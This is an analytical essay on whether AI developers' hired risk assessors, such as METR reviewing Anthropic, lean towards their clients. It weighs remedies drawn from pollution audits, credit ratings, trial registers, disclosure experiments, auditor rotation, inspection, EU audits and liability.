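Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. By the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself, because an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally have a conflict of interest. Joe Bak-Coleman has extended the charge of closeness to other assessors with a map of shared funders and staff.

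METR questioned Anthropic's claims in its November reports despite those ties, which answers part of this criticism. It doesn't answer the objection that METR lacks authority over Anthropic, because an assessor can be right about a company and still be unable to make it change.

Other critics worry that assessors gain from finding danger. Donors who fear AI may give more to an organisation that confirms their fears, and an assessor's work seems more important when the risks look larger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic, a developer, of using fear-mongering to get regulation that suited it. If he was right, a developer might sometimes want an alarming assessment, and an assessor could please both its client and its donors by writing one. The direction of any bias therefore depends on what the developer wants from a particular report.

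METR's record doesn't fit this charge very well either. It agreed that the risks were very low in the February report and low in the August report, and its 2025 trial found that AI slowed programmers down. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Donors could still influence which risks METR studies, and its treatment of any one risk can't rule that out.

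Both charges are hard to settle while readers have to trust an assessor's judgement. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies also don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. Cotra therefore argues that the evidence should be open to scrutiny. Readers who suspect METR of protecting Anthropic could then check the same data as readers who suspect it of exaggerating. Anthropic's redactions currently prevent this.

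### How strong is the evidence of a lean?

Nobody has shown that the published conclusions of commissioned AI assessments generally lean towards the developer. METR has challenged Anthropic's claims more than once, but it may be more independent than assessors that need developers' fees. There is much stronger evidence that clients influence what the public sees. Anthropic has made redactions, and some New York employers have withheld audits.

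Assessments could easily lean towards the developer without anyone having detected it. Suppose assigned assessors would reach an unfavourable verdict 40% of the time, and assessors chosen by developers only 20% of the time. Researchers would need about 80 assessments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference at the usual level of statistical significance. By November 2026, METR had published only five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and there was no matching set from assigned assessors. Because there is so little direct evidence, the record of auditors, rating agencies and forensic experts should still count for a lot, and it makes some lean likely when developers choose and pay their assessors.

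## Does it help if someone else chooses and pays the assessor?

If assessors lean towards the company that chooses and pays them, a regulator could have someone else do both. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best test of this idea, in which factories in the Indian state of Gujarat no longer chose or paid their own pollution auditors. The audits became much more accurate, but the reform also included checks on the auditors' work, and these may have been just as important.

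### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because inspections by the state's pollution board didn't seem to be working. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the factory and the board. Under the rules, the board could ban an auditor who filed a false report, and a factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

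Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. So many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements. The board thought the reports were too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

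The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 in a reformed system for two years and left 240 in the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of what they reported. The researchers had raised this money for the study, so the factories didn't pay into the pool.

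Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories in the old system, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings were within the limit, compared with 56% of the back-check readings.

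The reform reduced that gap of 29 percentage points by about 80%, to roughly 5 points, but it didn't end false reporting. For airborne particles, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of factories just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the reformed system. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. A stricter version of this comparison, which also subtracted the back-check readings, found a difference in the same direction but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

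Factories in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit didn't rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the board saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so more honest audits gave only the dirtiest factories a strong reason to change. The board threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

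### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who chose and paid the auditors. Every factory in the reformed system got randomly assigned auditors, the fixed fee and the back-checks together, and there were too few factories to test each part separately.

The parts probably depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help an auditor win work even with a fixed fee. An assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or take a bribe from the factory, if nobody checked the readings.

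Limited evidence on the separate parts of the reform suggests that checking audits and paying for accuracy mattered most. Reported pollution in the reformed system rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Audit firms that the colleges had recently back-checked also became more accurate at factories in the old system, perhaps because they realised they might be checked there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes could explain these results.

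The size of the improvement in Gujarat is also a poor guide to how much AI assessments would improve. Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently making up measurements, an extreme form of catering, and nobody has shown that AI assessors do anything similar. A fixed fee might also do much less to reduce advocacy bias. Random assignment could still help by preventing developers from choosing the assessors most likely to agree with them.

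### India's 2025 audit rules

Random assignment is now part of Indian national law. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules, which create a register of certified auditors who will be matched to projects by "a random assignment method". Auditors can't audit a project if they have a financial interest in it or wrote its impact assessment.

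However, the same rules let auditors take on audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company behind the project. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) explains that state pollution boards can hire the auditors for inspections, and companies can hire them to check their own compliance. The lottery may therefore apply only to audits that the authorities order, although this isn't clear from the rules. The rules also leave fees to later guidelines, so they don't guarantee the kind of central payment used in Gujarat.

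Before audits could begin, the government had to appoint an agency to run the system, and the agency had to certify and register the auditors. There is no evidence yet on whether these audits are more accurate than audits by auditors that companies choose. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary from Law and Other Things, warns that unclear authority and weak transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

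### The plan to assign credit raters

The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies to deals after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken, as HousingWire's *Dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals* reported. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the amendment's text.

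Under the amendment, the issuer of a structured product could not choose the agency that gave its first rating. A new board, made up mostly of investor representatives, would pick a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or another method, without considering the issuer's preference. The board would evaluate the agencies every year and could send more work to the accurate ones. The issuer would still pay the agency a "reasonable fee".

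An issuer could also have bought extra ratings from agencies it liked, as long as it told the public which rating came from the assigned agency. Investors would then have had at least one rating that the issuer hadn't shopped for.

Congress weakened the plan before it became law. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform of 2010, required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC then had to create an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", using Franken's version unless it found a better one. The law set a two-year deadline for the study but none for the system.

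The SEC's study, published in December 2012, examined three options, according to the law firm Orrick: assigning agencies, paying them differently, and changing an existing programme that gives agencies the data to rate products they weren't hired to rate. The study didn't choose between them and recommended only a public discussion. At that discussion in May 2013, the president of Standard & Poor's and most of the other industry guests opposed assigning agencies (Star Tribune (2013), *Franken's plan for ratings reform finds no SEC consensus*). One participant, a former Moody's Analytics director, concluded that the amendment was dead (Joffe (2013), *Mr. Ratings Reformer Goes to Washington*).

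The SEC never created the assignment system, although the instruction is still in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. No study had shown that assignment would fail. The law gave the SEC a lot of discretion, and most companies in the market didn't want the change.

### Objections to assignment

One objection is that an agency that gets its work by lottery has less reason to do it well. The Structured Finance Association (2021), a trade group, warned that the quality of service could fall. Franken's answer was to give accurate agencies more work, but it can take a decade to find out whether a rating was accurate. But competition for clients doesn't always reward quality. In Gujarat, auditors competing for clients charged less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements it was supposed to contain.

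Assessors also differ in skill. In 2011 the three largest rating agencies had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings on structured products. A lottery that gave every agency an equal chance would have sent complex deals to agencies with little experience of them, while a lottery weighted by experience would usually have picked one of the three largest.

The hardest objection to answer is that assignment gives power to whoever controls it. SIFMA (2011), which represents banks, securities firms and asset managers, warned that if a rating agency was pessimistic about a region's economy, politicians from that region might press the board to give it less work. Standard & Poor's had just downgraded US government debt, and SIFMA suggested that this could have led to calls to exclude the agency. SIFMA also feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved, despite any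 disclaimer.

SIFMA's members included companies that benefited from choosing their own raters, and SIFMA conceded that rules could manage the board's conflicts of interest. But its concern about political pressure applies strongly to AI. A government might want a lenient assessor for a domestic developer that is racing a foreign one, or a harsh assessor for a developer that has criticised it. A public lottery would make a particular draw hard to rig, but officials could still influence the results by deciding which assessors can enter.

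### How assignment could work for AI

Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled funding to paying assessors itself. A workable system would need a list of assessors, a source of money, a method of assignment and a way to check the work.

A public body, or a nonprofit under government supervision, could keep the list. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that certifies assessors in particular specialties, and a separate "auditor of auditors" that could remove those who do poor work. Neither developers nor established assessors should control the list, because developers could exclude strict assessors and established assessors could keep out competitors.

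The money could come from a compulsory levy on developers, based on something like revenue or training compute. If six developers each released four models a year and each model needed a $2 million assessment, the assessments would cost $48 million a year. Another $12 million for back-checks would bring the total to $60 million. Anthropic's planned investment in evaluation with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, so the industry could afford this.

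The levy has to be compulsory because a developer that provides 40% of a voluntary pool could threaten to leave. It should also cover the assessors' computing costs, so that they don't depend on free use of the developer's models. And the fee for each assessment must be high enough to pay for careful work, unlike the price of an ordinary audit in Gujarat.

The lottery should include only assessors who can do the job and are independent of the developer. Suppose the list has 15 assessors, and people with security clearance must test a new model for biological risks. Six assessors have the skills, four of those have enough cleared staff, and the developer owns shares in one of the four. The list-keeper would then draw from the remaining three. If no assessor had all the necessary skills, the list-keeper could assign a team from several organisations.

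A developer might try to use the conflict rules to disqualify an assessor it feared, by offering it a consulting contract that would remove it from the draw if it accepted. The list-keeper could prevent this by barring listed assessors from other paid work for developers. Assessors should be able to turn down an assignment, but they should have to explain why in writing, as Franken's amendment required of agencies. Otherwise, they could quietly avoid developers they didn't want to offend.

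A new assessor for every model would waste a lot of time learning how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex settings such as financial auditing. A longer assignment would give an AI assessor more time to understand the developer's systems, but also to grow close to its staff.

### What to back-check

Gujarat's auditors recorded thousands of readings a year, so repeating 20% of them gave plenty of evidence about which auditors were accurate. Repeating 20% of 24 AI assessments a year would cover only about five, spread among several assessors. Repeating a random sample of the tests within every assessment would be better.

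Suppose an assessor gets past a model's filters in 4 of 50 attempts, and a second team succeeds in 8 of 50. The difference could easily be due to chance. But if the assessor reported the lower success rate in nine out of ten such comparisons, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because an assessor equally as good as the second team would report the lower rate that often only about 1% of the time.

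When a second team back-checks a capability test and gets the model to complete a dangerous task that the first team said it couldn't do, the first team was wrong. But the first team may just have been more skilled if it got the model to do a task and the second team couldn't. So a bonus for matching the back-check, like the one in Gujarat, would be a mistake if it penalized assessors for finding more than the back-checkers did.

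Judgements are harder to check than tests. A second panel could read the same evidence without seeing the first assessor's conclusion, then judge for itself whether the model provides "meaningful help" to a novice. But paying assessors for agreeing with the panel could encourage them to guess its answer instead of reporting what they believe.

### Too few assessors

The small number of skilled AI assessors makes random assignment less useful. With three eligible assessors, a developer has a one in three chance of getting its favourite. That is still much better than letting the developer choose, but random assignment can't produce a sceptical assessor if none are on the list.

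Assignment can also do less because the assessors share staff, friends and donors. It stops a developer from picking the most favourable assessor, but the developer gains little from that choice when assessors make the same mistakes, and assignment doesn't correct those mistakes. Assignment would help more if the assessors all favoured developers because they wanted work from them, since developers would no longer control that work. But an assessor who hoped for a job at the developer would still have a reason to favour it.

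For the same reason, the back-checkers should come from outside the group that usually does the assessments. In Gujarat they worked at engineering colleges that could not compete for audits of the factories in the study. University laboratories or government scientists could back-check AI assessments, although many would need training first.

A reliable source of money might also attract new assessors. More auditors volunteered for Gujarat's reformed system than it needed, probably because the terms were better. But skilled AI assessors take longer to train than the Gujarat experiment lasted, so in its early years a lottery would probably draw from the same few organisations that developers choose now.

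### Who controls access?

An assigned assessor still needs access to the developer's models and records. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30% of the factories in each group submitted no report. Some had closed or didn't qualify, but the results suggest that the dirtiest factories in the old system were especially likely to avoid reporting. AI developers can usually refuse an assessment without breaking any law, so those with the most to hide would probably stay out of a voluntary lottery.

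India's 2025 rules give auditors assigned by the government the right to enter a site, take samples and see relevant documents. An AI law could similarly list the models, records and staff that every assigned assessor may see. If developers negotiated access after the draw, they could give more help to assessors they liked and hinder the others.

Developers might also prepare for the test. Gujarat's factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run cleaner on those days, which is one reason the back-checks were unannounced. An AI assessor should choose which version of the model to test and keep a digital fingerprint of it, so that back-checkers can confirm they are testing the same version.

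Having someone else choose and pay the assessor doesn't stop a developer from withholding or editing the finished report. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to the pollution board as well as to the factory. An AI assessor could likewise send its full report to the regulator and let the developer request redactions only in the public version. The regulator would then know what the public version left out.

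### Government evaluators

A government could instead employ the assessors. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that current proposals include a single independent testing body and a government agency that would approve AI systems before release. Government evaluators don't need developers' fees, and they can get security clearance more easily than most outsiders. If the law gave them a right of access, they would also depend less on developers' goodwill.

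Without that right, a developer could offer early access only to whichever country's evaluators seem most sympathetic. A government may also have its own reasons to want a favourable result, especially if its armed forces use the model or it considers the developer important to national security.

Making assessors public employees doesn't guarantee good assessments either. Gujarat introduced private auditors because its government inspections were failing, and American agencies wrote many vague environmental predictions even when no private developer was paying them. A government that tests every frontier model would also have to compete with developers and private assessors for many of the same specialists.

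A government could avoid some of this competition for staff by assigning private assessors and using its own experts only to recheck their work. It would need fewer experts, and a lenient assessor would risk being caught by someone who doesn't need the developer's business. But public checkers can come under pressure too. US insurance regulators, for example, withdrew their study of private credit ratings after the industry objected.

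## Do disclosure, conflict rules, rotation and liability reduce the bias?

Assigning assessors by lot would probably require a new law. Until one passes, developers will keep hiring their own assessors, and the available remedies can only limit how they use that power. Each remedy hinders some ways of getting a favourable report but not others. A public register, for example, makes it harder to hide a bad result but does nothing about an assessor who has sincerely come to share the client's view.

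### Registering assessments in advance

A register prevents selective disclosure only if the developer must enter each assessment before it knows the result. Otherwise, it would list only the favourable ones. If the developer had to register the assessor's name, the model version, the questions and the report's due date on the day it signed the contract, then hiring five assessors and publishing one report would leave four overdue entries that anyone could ask about. Readers could treat the silence as bad news, like the investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model who can see that an issuer bought a rating.

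The entry also needs to state the questions and the pass mark. Otherwise, an assessor could test for ten dangers and the developer could present the six reassuring results as the whole assessment. A developer may have a good reason to withhold a report that explains how to make a weapon, but it could usually still publish the verdict.

A register of contracts would not reveal all opinion shopping. In the invented biology case, it would show only one assessment, because the developer sounded out the other two assessors without hiring them. It also wouldn't reveal that a developer had read assessors' past reports and hired the most lenient assessor.

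### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence on registers comes from medicine. In 2000 the US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, where researchers list a trial and name the main outcome by which they will judge the treatment. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. None of the earlier trials had been registered in advance, while all of the later ones were registered before publication.

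A heart trial measures many outcomes, such as blood pressure, strokes and deaths, and a team that hadn't registered its main outcome in advance could look at the results before choosing one. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If those teams had been free to choose afterwards, almost half the later trials might have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many of the earlier teams switched outcomes.

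Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. The comparisons had not become tougher, since 64% of the later trials tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Drug companies were also still involved, providing some money or donated medicines for 23 of the 25 later trials. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. With so few trials and so many changes around 2000, Kaplan and Irvin do not say that registration caused the fall.

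The dates in their data give another reason for caution. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had received their first funding before 2000, so the teams must have registered them after they had started. Registration could still have stopped those teams from choosing an outcome after seeing the results, but it can't have influenced their original plans.

Researchers also break the rules of registers. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that US law required to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Only 41% had posted them within the one-year deadline, and 64% had posted them at all. An AI register would have far fewer entries, so a regulator could follow up late ones more easily. But "the patient died" is a much clearer outcome than "the model gave a novice meaningful help", and a developer could register a question vague enough to fit almost any result.

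### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest is meant to protect readers from catering and advocacy bias. Readers who know that the developer paid the assessor can trust the report less, but they don't know how much less, and the assessor may also respond to the disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. One group of participants saw each jar briefly from a distance and estimated its value. Advisers who could examine the jar closely sent them a suggestion. Advisers who were paid according to the estimators' accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who were paid more for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when they did.

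Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who had not been told, while the advisers earned more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

Later experiments show that the effect depends on the setting. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could decide in private. Someone reading an AI risk report at home should therefore feel little of this pressure, but a government official who meets the assessor every month may feel it.

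Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts of interest. In experiments by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid it if they would have to disclose it, and they then gave better advice. An AI assessor can likewise turn down a consulting contract from a developer. But it can't avoid depending on the developer for access to an unreleased model, so disclosing that dependence may change very little.

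Some AI guidelines now ask for detailed disclosure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) tells researchers to report funding and in-kind support, including access to a company's models, and to say who had authority over the study's design, analysis and publication.

METR's reports already include some of this. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) disclosed that the work was unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and that METR approved the final text. It also said it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. This is unusually frank, but readers still can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, if any. They have the same problem as the people estimating the coins, who knew the advice was biased but not by how much.

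### Who paid for FrontierMath?

A disclosure can also come too late to be useful. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

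OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, along with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

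Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, but that version was different from the one OpenAI had tested and probably used less computing power. Because OpenAI's role was disclosed late, though, the mathematicians couldn't consider it when deciding whether to contribute, and early readers of the benchmark paper had no reason to ask who had seen the answers.

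FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not danger, but companies that make private tests for AI models can have similar conflicts of interest. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that many of these companies do business with the developers whose models they evaluate. It adds that a company's expert annotators may prefer models trained on that company's data, which could bias the results even if everyone follows the rules.

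### The assessors' own standard

A conflict rule can go further than disclosure by banning a tie. The main attempt at such rules for AI assessors is AEF-1, a standard and checklist that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR staff contributed to the standard. Assessors therefore helped write the rules for their own independence. This isn't unusual for a young profession. American accountants, for example, set their own auditing standards until Congress created a public board in 2002.

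Much of AEF-1 addresses scope control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises AEF-1's main conditions. An assessor needs to be able to send the model open-ended queries and, ideally, examine its internal workings. The assessor also needs enough computing power and time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results are presented. An assessor given three weeks and one filtered model would struggle to meet these conditions.

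AEF-1 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes questions about specific ties, such as whether any of the evaluator's staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, is stricter in some ways. It says that embedded assessors should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, accept any reward that depends on their findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the companies. Accenture, a major customer of Anthropic, would seem to fail the last condition. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and several heads of assessment organisations, but it doesn't bind any developer.

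Under the letter's proposals, developers would also embed several assessors and let them report how their conclusions differ. Developers would then gain less from opinion shopping, since they couldn't show readers only the most favourable view. Redactions would have to go through a time-limited process and could protect only a short list of interests, including security, privacy and intellectual property. This restriction might not have helped readers of METR's November assessment, because Anthropic could plausibly claim that the material it cut was intellectual property.

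### Job offers, competitors and future access

Joe Bak-Coleman published his map of assessors' funders and staff on 28 November 2026. Some people involved with the forum pointed him to AEF-1 in response, and he replied five days later with a detailed attack on it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an assessor who leaves a developer, gives his shares to his sister, and then evaluates the company while it is offering to quadruple his salary. He argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

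His strongest criticism concerns employment. The question about staff who "simultaneously" work for the developer doesn't cover someone who left last month or has a job offer waiting. Conflict policies elsewhere usually look back over several years, and the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives examples of the gap in AEF-1:

- One of the people on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
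- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's report on four developers, including OpenAI. His recent job doesn't appear in the report's AEF-1 checklist.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to its published report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that covered the same model.

None of these cases shows that anyone changed a finding. METR disclosed the job talks itself, in the list Bak-Coleman cites, even though the checklist question didn't require it. AEF-1's general rule on disclosing potential conflicts is also broad enough to cover a job offer. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer only the questions on it, and an assessor less careful than METR could leave the offer out. American audit firms have a tougher rule. Their staff must report any job talks with a client, and the firm must take those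 staff off the audit.

AEF-1 also does little to restrict control of assessors by a developer's competitors. It bans organisational or financial control only by the developer under assessment, so Anthropic could in principle control an assessor of OpenAI. Another clause would require the assessor to disclose a competitor's shareholding. Bak-Coleman applies this point to Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in 2025, but acknowledges that it's unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over it. He prefers the approach of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

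His last example, in which an imagined assessor worries that a critical report will mean no more invitations, is harder to fix with a conflict rule. AEF-1 sets conditions for one evaluation at a time, whereas Adan and colleagues ask whether an assessor can keep working from one model to the next. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and judged that assessors who designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing and model access they relied on, had partial independence at most. The forum's letter says that developers must not retaliate against assessors for unflattering findings. But a developer that quietly invites someone else next time could always say it wanted different expertise.

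Brundage and colleagues propose closing the employment gap with cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop for an assessor who will accept weaker ones. With cooling-off periods, the field would lose some of its few experts, many of whom learned their skills at AI companies. There is no evidence yet on whether AEF-1 or rules like these change what assessors conclude.

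### Rotating the auditor

Rotation is meant to stop an assessor from growing too close to a client or too dependent on its fees. The European Union generally requires large listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow longer. The United States lets companies keep the same firm but requires the partner in charge of the audit to change every five years. In 2011, the US audit regulator considered requiring companies to change firms as well, but it dropped the idea after strong opposition from companies and Congress.

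Italy has required audit firms to rotate since 1975, so it has the longest record. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that a new firm spent about 17% more hours than normal on its first audit. However, the quality of the audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later, apparently because new auditors need time to learn where a company's problems are. In Spain, which briefly had a rotation rule in the 1990s, Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) found no sign that it had made auditors more willing to warn that a client might fail.

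Changing the partner within a firm looks more promising. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data on the corrections that auditors demanded before companies published their accounts. When a partner had to rotate, auditors demanded more corrections in the old partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. The old partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon review the files. Changing only the partner also preserved the firm's knowledge of the client, which a new firm would have lacked.

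Rotation does nothing to prevent opinion shopping when the client picks the replacement, and it gives the client a regular excuse to shop. The small supply of AI assessors is another problem. If three organisations can test a model for biological risks and each must leave after two years, a developer will have to go back to one of them after six years. Rotating the team leader within the same organisation would be easier, although a small organisation may have only one person who can do the job.

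### Inspecting the auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers to check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinion. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor who caters to a client now risks getting caught.

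The PCAOB could inspect auditors in some countries but not others, which helped researchers measure the effect of its inspections. Many foreign companies are listed in the United States, and some governments, notably China's, refused for years to let American inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016) compared the auditors of these companies. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries differed in other ways too, so inspections may not explain all of the difference. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) instead used differences in when the inspections took effect and found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news afterwards, which suggests that investors considered the accounts more credible.

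Of the remedies that leave the client in charge of hiring, inspection has the best evidence. As with Gujarat's back-checks, auditors know that someone else may examine their work. Inspections also need protection from interference by auditors. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after some of its staff used leaked lists of the PCAOB's planned inspections to improve their files before the inspectors arrived. The lists came from people at the PCAOB, including one who had left to join KPMG.

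An inspector of AI assessors would need to see their notes and test records, but developers' contracts could restrict access to them. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much developer control over an assessor's notes or records could undermine the assessment's independence. The inspector could check whether an assessor had done the tests it described but, with so few settled standards, could not easily tell whether the conclusion was too lenient.

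### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit of whether they comply with the act. The audit covers, among other duties, their duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. Each company chooses its own auditor.

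The act limits that choice with several conflict rules. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any in the next 12. It can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the report. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but regulators get the full report and an explanation of the cuts.

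The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and the largest accounting firms wrote most of them. Many ended in a negative overall opinion. This is limited evidence against catering to clients, because the European Commission's rules make the overall opinion negative if the company fails on even one obligation. The auditors' findings on most individual obligations were favourable.

Critics of the first round were most concerned about the audits of systemic risk. The act sets no numerical standard for these risks, and auditors could start from the benchmarks a company used to monitor its own compliance. They often examined whether the company had followed a reasonable process, not whether its conclusions about the risk were right. The audits therefore seem to have been most useful on specific duties, such as providing a way to report illegal content, and least useful on questions that resemble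 an AI risk assessment. Nobody has compared these audits with audits by assigned auditors, so we can't tell from them how far the conflict rules reduced any bias.

### Suing the assessor

An assessor who might have to pay damages for a careless report has a reason to resist pressure from a client. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the risk of losing future business restrains rating agencies, and liability would add the risk of damages. Liability discourages assessors from catering to clients and may encourage them to insist on a wider scope. It has less effect on advocacy bias, because an assessor who sincerely believes a report has no reason to expect a lawsuit.

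Credit rating agencies avoided this risk for decades. American courts often treated published ratings as opinions on matters of public concern, which the First Amendment protects even when they are wrong. Investors usually had no contract with the agency, so they struggled to show that it owed them a duty of care. From 1982, an SEC rule also exempted the main agencies from the liability that other experts, such as auditors, face when a company includes their work in its offer documents.

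Rating agencies' legal protection weakened after the financial crisis. In 2009 a federal judge in New York ruled that free speech did not protect ratings shown only to a small group of investors. In 2012 an Australian court held Standard & Poor's liable for giving a AAA rating to a complex financial product on which local councils had lost most of their money. In 2015 Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states over its ratings before the crisis.

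After Congress abolished the SEC exemption in 2010, the agencies refused to let issuers include ratings in their offer documents. The market for new bonds backed by loans briefly froze because the SEC's rules required those ratings, and the SEC then agreed not to enforce the requirement. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) studied corporate bond ratings after the reform, which had also made agencies easier to sue in other ways. Ratings became lower but not more accurate. The agencies gave more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have lowered their ratings to protect themselves.

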